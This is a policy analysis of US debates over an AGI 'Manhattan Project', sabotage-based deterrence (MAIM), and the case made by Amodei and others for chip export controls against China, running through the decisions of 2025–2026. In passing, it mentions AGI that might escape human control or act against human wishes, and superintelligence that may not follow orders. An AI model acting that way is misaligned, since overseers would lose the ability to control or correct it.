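In February 2025 Axios interviewed two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver. Kuiken recalled what he had told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table", so the proposal seems to have been his. He did not mention Aschenbrenner or any other source in the edited excerpt of the interview.

Kuiken could have gotten the idea from many other sources, including the heads of the leading AI companies. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who brought those executives to private meetings with senators in 2023.

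Kuiken argued for the project mainly because he thought everyone in the field was heading towards AGI and the United States had to get there first. He had also told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than expected.

This helps explain why the report contains so little about Chinese AGI efforts. Kuiken was asking his colleagues to act before they had proof, as governments often do when a mistake could be disastrous. But if a lack of evidence is no reassurance, no finding about China could count against a race, and a Chinese official could use the same reasoning about the United States.

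Axios asked whether DeepSeek's new model, released a few weeks before the interview, had made the commissioners feel more urgency. Kuiken treated the model as the kind of surprise he had warned about. It was a fair point, since the report had put Chinese companies at least a year behind. The model also showed that a Chinese company could make rapid progress without a Manhattan Project.

Axios also asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks, but said that most people would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. That is a good answer to concerns about who will control AGI, but it does not address the possibility that nobody can. When asked about regulation, Schriver, who had been the Pentagon's senior official for Asia in Trump's first term, said he would be more worried if America were "asleep at the switch as China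 surged ahead".

Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details of its design to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plant that made plutonium for the bomb. The government owned both the plant and the bomb, but the commission never specified who would own an AGI built with public money.

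### A project that spies could ruin

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to work out what such a programme would involve. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. The State Department had paid for an earlier report of theirs. For this one, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out what ideas politicians would now consider.

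In their opening pages, the brothers cite the commission's recommendation as part of a growing call for government involvement and write that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. They link to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay itself. This shows that consultants writing for a defence audience saw all three as part of one story, but not that the commissioners did, which the brothers don't claim. They also mention that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, so those discussions are another possible source for Kuiken.

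Harris and Harris share the commission's aim but think money and speed would be wasted without security. They believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They describe a possible race in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, China steals what it needs, Chinese agents quietly sabotage the American work, and Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence. The commission's proposal would then fund China's programme as well as America's.

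They group the problems under four headings:

- Datacentres contain Chinese-made parts that an enemy could use for spying or sabotage, and moving production to America would take years.
- AI companies have weak defences against hackers and against employees whom a foreign government can pressure.
- Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence will follow orders, and a weapon that behaves unpredictably is of little use.
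- One person or a small group might gain unchecked power, so the project would need something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

The commission's recommendation does not cover the last two. To deal with the first, the brothers want the government to consider starting work within months on a secure datacentre that would draw a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. They also want the project to disrupt similar efforts abroad.

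Much of their evidence is hard to check because most of the people they quote are anonymous and they blacked out parts of the text. They also cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese companies. These cases make it plausible that spies target AI companies, but not that spies are inside all of them. Their evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is thinner. The brothers write that "the race to superintelligence is already on", but they mainly point to Chinese infrastructure spending that "could be viewed as" a first move towards a national strategy.

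### Deterrence by sabotage

If America could disrupt a Chinese project, China could presumably disrupt an American one. This is the starting point of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published a month earlier. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. All three want America to stay ahead in AI, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect it to fail. They argue as follows:

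1. A country that had the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a country that lost control of one might destroy them. Its rivals would see both possibilities as threats to their survival.
2. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, since afterwards it would be too late.
3. They would have the means to do it. Spies could follow the work, and hackers could spoil the training of a model or damage the equipment. As a last resort, missiles could destroy the datacentres, which are too big to hide.
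4. A government that understood this would not expect a bid for sole control to succeed, and would have less reason to attempt one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper says that MAIM already exists to some degree, and that governments could make it more stable by making clear how they would respond to a dangerous project, building large datacentres away from cities, and working towards inspections. On this view, the commission made a basic mistake by telling Congress to announce a race, because a public programme for "acquiring" AGI would show China exactly what to attack.

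The main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that governments wouldn't know when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is easy to detect, and the threat of retaliation deters it. MAIM requires a government to act in advance, based on a guess about how close its rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a datacentre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Progress from better algorithms is even harder to detect by satellite. A government that waited for proof might act only after an intelligence explosion was over, while one that acted early might bomb an ordinary commercial building in a country with nuclear weapons.

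Supporters can answer that spies inside the companies would learn what satellites cannot show. If Harris and Harris are right about how badly the companies protect themselves, China already has that access. But the brothers want to end it, and to some extent *Superintelligence Strategy* does too, because it aims to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Better security would make it harder for rivals to judge how far a project had got, and a frightened government might then attack sooner. The threat of sabotage looks more plausible as a reason for caution about a Manhattan Project than as a system two governments could rely on for decades.

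### Would a project make China race?

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, raised a milder version of the same worry in an early 2025 paper on five problems that AGI would pose for national security. AGI might produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries more gradually, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human wishes. The pursuit of AGI might also make the world less stable, even if nobody ever built it.

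In an interview that RAND published about the paper, Mitre said that a Manhattan Project made "perfect sense" for someone whose only concern was keeping America's lead, but that it might also spur China to race, which would make the world more unstable. He said a ban on further development would lower the risk of an AI escaping human control but might let China or another country get ahead. He advised considering all five problems together and avoiding a policy that solves one at the expense of the rest.

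Mitre offered no evidence that China would react in this way, but the commission's chapter describes a similar reaction. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957. USCC reports that the defeat set off a national effort, and two months later the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI. If a board game could help to produce that response, an official American race to AGI might well produce a larger one. But China might also decide to race without any provocation, and then America would have held back and lost time for nothing. The danger Mitre describes is greatest if China has not yet decided whether to race, and the commission's report does not establish whether it has.

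Mitre himself recommends only that the government follow the technology closely enough to avoid being surprised, and that military cyber specialists experiment with the best models. He does not know whether AGI is near, and neither proposal depends on Aschenbrenner's forecast being right.

Mitre had worked at the Pentagon, where he helped set up its main AI office. He thought people in the technology industry were right to raise the alarm but were "a little out of their depth" on national security. He also thought many security officials had not kept up with the technology. An essay that confidently covers both subjects could easily impress readers who know only one of them.

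### What Washington did with the idea

When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still showing the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with a budget bill. Private companies had started to spend on the scale that the commission wanted the government to encourage. In January, OpenAI and its partners had joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in datacentres. They planned to raise the money from investors, which weakened the case for public funding.

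The administration did take up the name. In the spring of 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, began calling AI "the next Manhattan Project". In November, a year after the commission reported, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The mission is meant to speed up science, whereas the commission proposed paying private companies to reach AGI before China.

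The shared name is weak evidence that Wright or Trump was following the commission. American politicians have compared ambitious research programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades. Wright also had his own reason to use the name, because his department grew out of the wartime project and still owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge that worked on the bomb.

Congress dealt with AGI more directly in the defence bill it passed in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI. The committee is to study where the technology is going and how the armed forces should prepare, a task closer to Mitre's advice than to Kuiken's.

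## What AI company leaders argued about chip exports

Tightening export controls requires much less of a government than a Manhattan Project. The Commerce Department can write the rules without new money from Congress, and it had done so twice by the end of 2023. Between July 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei both wrote about chip exports for a general audience. Both described AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, but only Amodei argued mainly for keeping chips out of China.

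### Two plans for a coalition

Altman's article "Who will control the future of AI?" appeared in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) reports that he called this the "urgent question of our time" and wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over authoritarian AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future and urges US* lists his four requests: robust security measures, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI, and new models for global norms.

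Altman wanted clear export controls, not necessarily strict ones. A company planning datacentres abroad needs to know which chips it may install there, and a lenient rule can settle that as well as a strict one. The first published objections came from people who wanted more regulation at home. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress to require safe AI. Its statement, *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called them insufficient.

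In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, though he presented the plan only as his current best guess. Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar order, since it would also have offered China terms only once America was clearly winning.

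Amodei then took the argument to the incoming administration. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, which he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that by 2027 AI would "likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering". They expected it to finish tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons and curing diseases. The forecast is firmer than the one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had said that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or might take much longer.

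Pottinger lent the article his standing in Republican foreign policy circles, which Amodei lacked. The two men also argued that China could not easily replace American chips. They described the best Chinese AI chips, Huawei's Ascend series, as substantially less capable than Nvidia's leading product. They said no notable cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China, and took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to supply its own market.

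### The DeepSeek essay

Two weeks after the Journal article, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek said it had spent about $6 million training V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had apparently done for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions. Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January and argued that the controls now mattered even more.

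Amodei begins by arguing that developers who spend more on training get better models, and that the improvement is smooth enough to plan around. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

The cost of reaching any given level also keeps falling, as engineers find better methods and chip makers sell better hardware. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei claims that companies still spend the original $10 million, or more, to get a better model, because they expect better models to be worth so much. If he is right, cheaper training increases the demand for chips.

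Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on ever larger amounts of text. In 2024 they added a stage in which a model practises maths, coding and similar tasks and earns rewards for right answers. Spending on this stage was still so low that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei thought R1 had appeared at a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply. He expected this period to end quickly, once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the new stage.

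### Was DeepSeek's cost on trend?

The best-known part of the essay is a short calculation about V3. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American model he compares it with, 9 to 12 months earlier, so by the end of 2024 an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. V3 was not equally good. He puts it behind by a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that an American company could have reached V3's level for half the money it spent on its own model. Multiplying the two factors gives:

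4 (a year's fall in cost) × 2 (the gap in quality) = 8

Anyone following the trend should therefore have expected a Chinese model to cost an eighth as much as the American one. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's $6 million would be exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $48 million, but if Sonnet cost $30 million, the reduction would be only fivefold, less than the trend predicts.

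The result depends heavily on the fourfold rate, for which he had limited evidence. A 2020 paper by his own team had estimated a rate of 1.68. He says progress has probably sped up a good deal since then, and that the older figure leaves out gains in efficiency and hardware.

| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected saving for a model of V3's quality | American training cost that would put $6 million on trend |
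|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (the 2020 estimate) | 3.4 times | about $20 million |
| 3 times (roughly Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms) | 6 times | about $36 million |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 8 times | about $48 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek beat the trend only in the first row, and the figure in that row is almost certainly too low. This conclusion looks fairly robust, but outsiders cannot confirm it because Amodei declined to give Anthropic's exact figure.

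He adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all tests, and cost customers about a tenth as much. This shows that large price cuts were normal in the industry, but a price includes a profit margin and is weak evidence of what training cost.

Amodei's other, stronger objection is that the $6 million figure covers one training run and leaves out research, failed attempts and larger experimental models, so it isn't comparable to the billions in a whole company's budget. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many.

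A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether Amodei had deliberately played down R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without human-written examples of reasoning. The team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, thought R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1. If models can learn to reason without human examples, developers need fewer such examples and can use more computing power. If Amodei did leave this out, he omitted a point that supported his view that chips matter most.

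### Millions of chips and two worlds

Amodei argued that DeepSeek changed nothing fundamental. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would "definitely" have that many chips by then. He considered it an open question whether China would too, and described what would follow in each case.

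Amodei argues that if China gets the chips, both countries will have advanced AI, but he does not expect them to stay balanced. He thinks China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get the chips, he expects that only the United States and its allies will have advanced AI, at least for a while, and that they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

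He writes that only well-enforced export controls can prevent China from getting millions of chips. A smuggler could hide $1 billion of trade, enough to cover DeepSeek's reported stock, but $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. The case for controls therefore holds even if there is a good deal of smuggling, as long as it stays far below the scale he thinks the most powerful AI will require.

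In a footnote, Amodei says that the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. About a week later, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk asked him about the tension between export controls and a belief that AI will make people everywhere better off. The same chips can run a drug-discovery model or a weapons-design model, and a country without them would depend on American companies and the US government for the medical benefits.

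His own figures also imply a limit to what the controls can do. If they held a Chinese company to 50,000 chips while an American one trained on one to three million, the American company would have 20 to 60 times as many. If the cost of a given capability also fell fourfold every year and Chinese engineers kept up with every improvement, the Chinese company could match the American model two to three years later. The delay would be longer if much of the fall in cost came from better chips, which the controls would keep from the Chinese company. On these assumptions, the controls would delay a Chinese superintelligence but not prevent it, so their value depends on what happens during the delay.

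### Which steps depend on the date

The forecast for 2026–2027 takes up only a sentence or two of the essay, but some of the other steps depend on it.

| Step in the argument | Does it need AGI soon? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power makes better models | No | Developers have seen this at every scale so far |
| Companies spend efficiency gains on better models | No | It needs only buyers who will pay for the improvement |
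| China cannot make enough good chips for itself | Yes | Amodei expects it to close the gap in time |
| A temporary lead can become a lasting one | Yes, relative to Chinese chip-making | AI has to speed up AI research before China catches up |
| Large-scale smuggling is hard to hide | No | The obstacle is the volume of trade |
| Chips would strengthen an authoritarian army and police | No | Present-day AI is already useful to both |

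An official who thinks AGI is decades away could accept every step marked "no" and support chip controls for ordinary military reasons, as American officials did when they wrote the 2022 rules. That official would weigh the benefits against Nvidia's lost sales and friction with allies. To someone who expects AGI in 2027, those drawbacks are trivial compared with the chance to decide which countries have it first. The short timeline mainly makes the controls more urgent, so that a useful policy becomes what Amodei calls an existentially important one.

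In two footnotes to *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off, because China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, and sales would only help China in the meantime. But he also says that controls cannot hold China back for more than a few years. If AGI comes in 2040, a few years' delay in the late 2020s would probably make little difference to who gets it first.

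### A lead to spend on safety

The main text of Amodei's January 2026 essay is blunter than his earlier writing on chips. He calls chips and chip-making tools the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI and says blocking their export may be the most important single action available. Supporters of sales had argued that America wins when the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares that argument to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

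Amodei also gives a reason for chip controls that is missing from the DeepSeek essay. He thinks democracies cannot simply slow down, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. But he argues that denying rivals chips first would give democracies a "buffer" of a few years to build AI more carefully and still finish ahead. Aschenbrenner had made a similar case for a two-year lead. Amodei's version presents chip controls as a safety policy, which might appeal to people who dislike talk of beating China.

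Amodei acknowledges that a lead over China does not slow the American companies that are racing one another, and he wants a common legal framework to govern that race. Without one, the companies might use the lead to go faster. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both parts of this plan, chip controls and regulation.

### Do controls build up Chinese chip-makers?

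Opponents of chip export controls argue that the controls create customers for Huawei, because Chinese companies have little reason to put up with its chips if they can buy Nvidia's. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece, says that the controls gave America's rivals a reason to build their own infrastructure "when we should have been getting them hooked on ours". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an analysis of the Trump administration's technology policy, describes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, making a similar argument.

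Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told the House select committee on competition with China that the country was trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain. Chan describes this as happening in the face of the controls, but that does not mean the controls caused it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its industrial plan a year later, long before the first broad American rules. This supports Amodei's reply that China was determined to have its own chips anyway.

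His reply is less convincing about how fast China would become self-sufficient. A government can want self-sufficiency for years and make slow progress while its companies buy better foreign products. By blocking those products, the controls probably moved Chinese money and engineers towards Chinese chips. The disagreement therefore depends, again, on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before Huawei can produce enough good chips, a stronger Huawei in 2035 is an acceptable tradeoff. If it arrives later, the controls might have helped to build a competitor that America can no longer cut off.

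### Do efficiency gains weaken them?

Brookings had used DeepSeek's release to argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently, and Chan argued much the same in testimony. Chinese companies have less computing power and far less capital than American ones, so they have had to look for more efficient algorithms and engineering.

Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since DeepSeek had not been much shorter of resources than its American competitors. More importantly, he expects American companies to adopt any efficient method and run it on many more chips. A method that doubles what 50,000 chips can do will also double what a million can do, so the twentyfold gap remains. This second argument is sound for methods that developers publish, as DeepSeek did, but weaker for any purpose that requires only a fixed level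 of capability, such as designing a certain weapon. Efficiency gains will eventually make that level achievable with the smaller number of chips.

Chinese executives have given the export controls more credit than American critics of the controls have. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It also reports him as saying that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with America in the use of AI in the short term. Both executives had a reason to complain, since they wanted Washington to relax the rules, but they had no obvious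 reason to give undue credit to a policy they hoped was failing.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a chip that is a quarter as efficient can still be the better choice for running a model if power costs less than a quarter as much. This argument is worth taking seriously because China's generating capacity is growing rapidly. However, it leaves out the price of the chips and the buildings that house them, which can cost more than the power. Cheap power also doesn't help a company that cannot obtain enough chips of any kind.

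Amodei has since conceded that distillation is another way around the controls. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one, which takes much less computing power than starting from scratch. He took no position in January 2025 on reports that DeepSeek had done this. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that industrial-scale distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and can bring its best models to within a few months of America's. He maintained that it could not put China ahead, but a gap of a few months would leave democracies with almost no extra time to work on safety.

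He also wrote of "rampant smuggling" in that statement, six months after describing the controls as simple measures that "appear to mostly just work". That June, Feith (2026) had told the Senate Banking Committee that news of smuggling and loopholes pointed to leaks of "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology. Rampant smuggling doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's original claim that nobody could hide a trade in millions of chips, because it can occur on a smaller scale. But his confidence that officials were closing loopholes fast enough looks less justified.

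### The company's interest

Anthropic's Chinese competitors often charge much less than it does. The company also needs enormous numbers of chips, which will be easier to get if Chinese companies cannot bid for them. *The AI Arms Race* says chip sales to China would be bad for Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reduces the DeepSeek essay to a preference for living under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned.

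Amodei has answered the charge more than once. "It's not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), adding that Anthropic applied the same principle at every layer of the business. The company had stopped selling its models to Chinese-owned customers that month, which it could cite as evidence that it was willing to lose revenue. In July 2026 he wrote that protecting American companies from competition had "never been my goal", and he opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), even though a ban would have shielded Anthropic from competition.

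His refusal to support such a ban is the best evidence for his sincerity, since Anthropic would probably have gained more from it than from the chip controls. The ban on Chinese-owned customers is weaker evidence, because it cost Anthropic little compared with what the company earned elsewhere.

Amodei's sincerity matters most for the claims that readers can't check themselves, unlike the number of chips a large datacentre needs. He did not publish the cost of Sonnet, the fourfold rate was his guess, and much of his confidence in the 2026–2027 date came from seeing Anthropic's unreleased work. Officials who relied on these claims were trusting a man with money at stake. So were officials who listened to Huang, because Nvidia profits from selling chips to China.

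*The AI Arms Race* also attacks Anthropic for hiring former Biden officials, whom it treats as opponents of Trump's policy. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, had worked on the National Security Council. But in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to maintain America's lead, and on chip exports he asked Trump to be stricter than Biden had been.

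Altman has faced the same objection. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) says that his July agenda focused on getting the government to give him more money and contained no concrete safety proposals. Of his four requests, the one for infrastructure would help OpenAI most directly. Each man's main request to the government suited his company's needs, though both policies might also have been good for the country.

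### Where Altman and Amodei stand now

Amodei still wants to keep chips from China, and he has also called for more government oversight of AI. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to tighten export controls and oversee testing of AI models for national security risks. That July, the company asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes him listing export controls among policies with "common-sense appeal" across the political spectrum.

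Anthropic published a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028, a year after the end of the range Dario Amodei gave for the two possible worlds in his DeepSeek essay. The paper says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that export controls have protected it. A short delay in the predicted date does little to weaken the argument for controls, but each further year gives Chinese chip-makers more time to catch up.

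His attitude to China changed more. In January 2026 he was sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. In July he wrote that safety testing would have to be global to work, that the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part, and that this might be possible. By September he was calling for coordination on the pace of AI development, though he still wanted the chip controls.

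Altman's position has shifted more visibly on models than on chips. In late July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Nvidia and Amazon were among the 235 companies that signed, and Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI added its name later. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides in the dispute over whether to spread AI widely or restrict it. His position is partly consistent with 2024, when he hoped that other countries would choose American AI over the authoritarian alternative. Amodei agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

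## How the case for chip controls fared in Washington

After January 2025, Amodei kept asking for tighter chip controls, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia asked for looser ones. From May 2025 until early 2026, most of the important decisions favoured Huang. The largest move toward tighter controls came in November 2026, days after Huang resigned over a scandal.

### Four years of decisions

The two basic rules, issued in October 2022 and October 2023, came before any of the essays. Most of the later dates in the table come from Feith's June 2026 Senate testimony and, for November 2026, from Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The last column shows whose position each decision suited, regardless of why it was made.

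| Date | What the government did | Whom it suited |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chip-making tools for China | Earlier than the essays |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries | Earlier than the essays |
| January 2025 | Announced the AI diffusion rule, with licences required almost worldwide | Amodei |
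| April 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Amodei |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Huang |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Huang |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 | Huang |
| January 2026 | Wrote the H200 decision into the licensing rules | Huang |
| May 2026 | Said that Chinese companies abroad need a licence for Nvidia's best chips | Amodei |
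| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and blacklisted the datacentre company Megaspeed | Amodei |

The Biden administration announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week after Amodei and Pottinger's article in the Wall Street Journal. It set chip quotas for many countries, gave 18 close partners much easier access, and for the first time controlled the weights of advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said it would help build "a trusted technological ecosystem around the world". This resembles Amodei's coalition of democracies, but officials could not have drafted such a long rule in a week, so the resemblance is poor evidence that they took the idea from him.

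Nvidia called the AI diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Anthropic defended the rule, and at the end of April 2025 it published a submission asking the Commerce Department to keep it and to reduce the number of chips that buyers in second-tier countries could get without a licence. Two weeks later the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule burdened industry, caused friction with the second-tier countries and had "stifled American innovation". Nvidia had made much the same complaint about innovation in January, though the foreign governments had also objected to the rule.

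The withdrawal seems to have accidentally opened a gap in the controls. Biden's officials had incorporated the older limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the diffusion rule. Once Commerce stopped enforcing it, Feith told the senators, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Trump had repeatedly said that Chinese buyers could not have those chips. Commerce issued its clarification on a Sunday, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule.

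The H20 ban of April 2025 is the closest match to one of Amodei's requests. He had argued for it in January, eleven weeks before the administration imposed it, but officials were reportedly discussing limits on the H20 the week he published his essay. The administration lifted the ban in July, the same month its AI Action Plan promised to deny adversaries advanced computing power.

Trade talks with China probably affected the controls more than any argument about AGI. In 2025 Commerce extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a company already on it, then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced the suspension as part of the talks.

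### "Minimal" exports

In December 2025, after speaking to President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, and the American government was to take 25% of the sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing each application. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips and that the Chinese buyer had adequate security, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for the test, the government could collect its share through a 25% tariff on chips imported for customers abroad.

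Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee during questioning in July 2026 that "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In his prepared statement for the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler did not mention the H200. He mainly asked for money, including enough to raise the number of enforcement staff from 299 to 669.

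Kessler was describing deliveries, but his department had approved far more chips than that. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records, which the committee's chairman released in November, show it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026, none of which had shipped by then. The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Amodei had argued that the whole purpose of the controls was to keep China well short of millions of chips, and these licences would have taken it much of the way to that number.

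The H200 chips stayed out of China partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases. In January, Chinese officials reportedly told technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales, and it later stopped shipping the chip to China. Feith suggested that some Chinese officials wanted to force their companies to use Huawei's chips, while others might be holding out for Blackwells. So for most of 2026, Amodei got close to the result he wanted, although the White House had rejected his advice.

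### Nvidia's case

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He does not argue for unrestricted sales, but he thinks America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

Huang would like Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia. On 1 December he gave House members the familiar warning that banning all sales to China would help Huawei. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the China hawks. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for American research, and that smuggling shows how easily chips get past existing controls but doesn't show that stricter ones would work.

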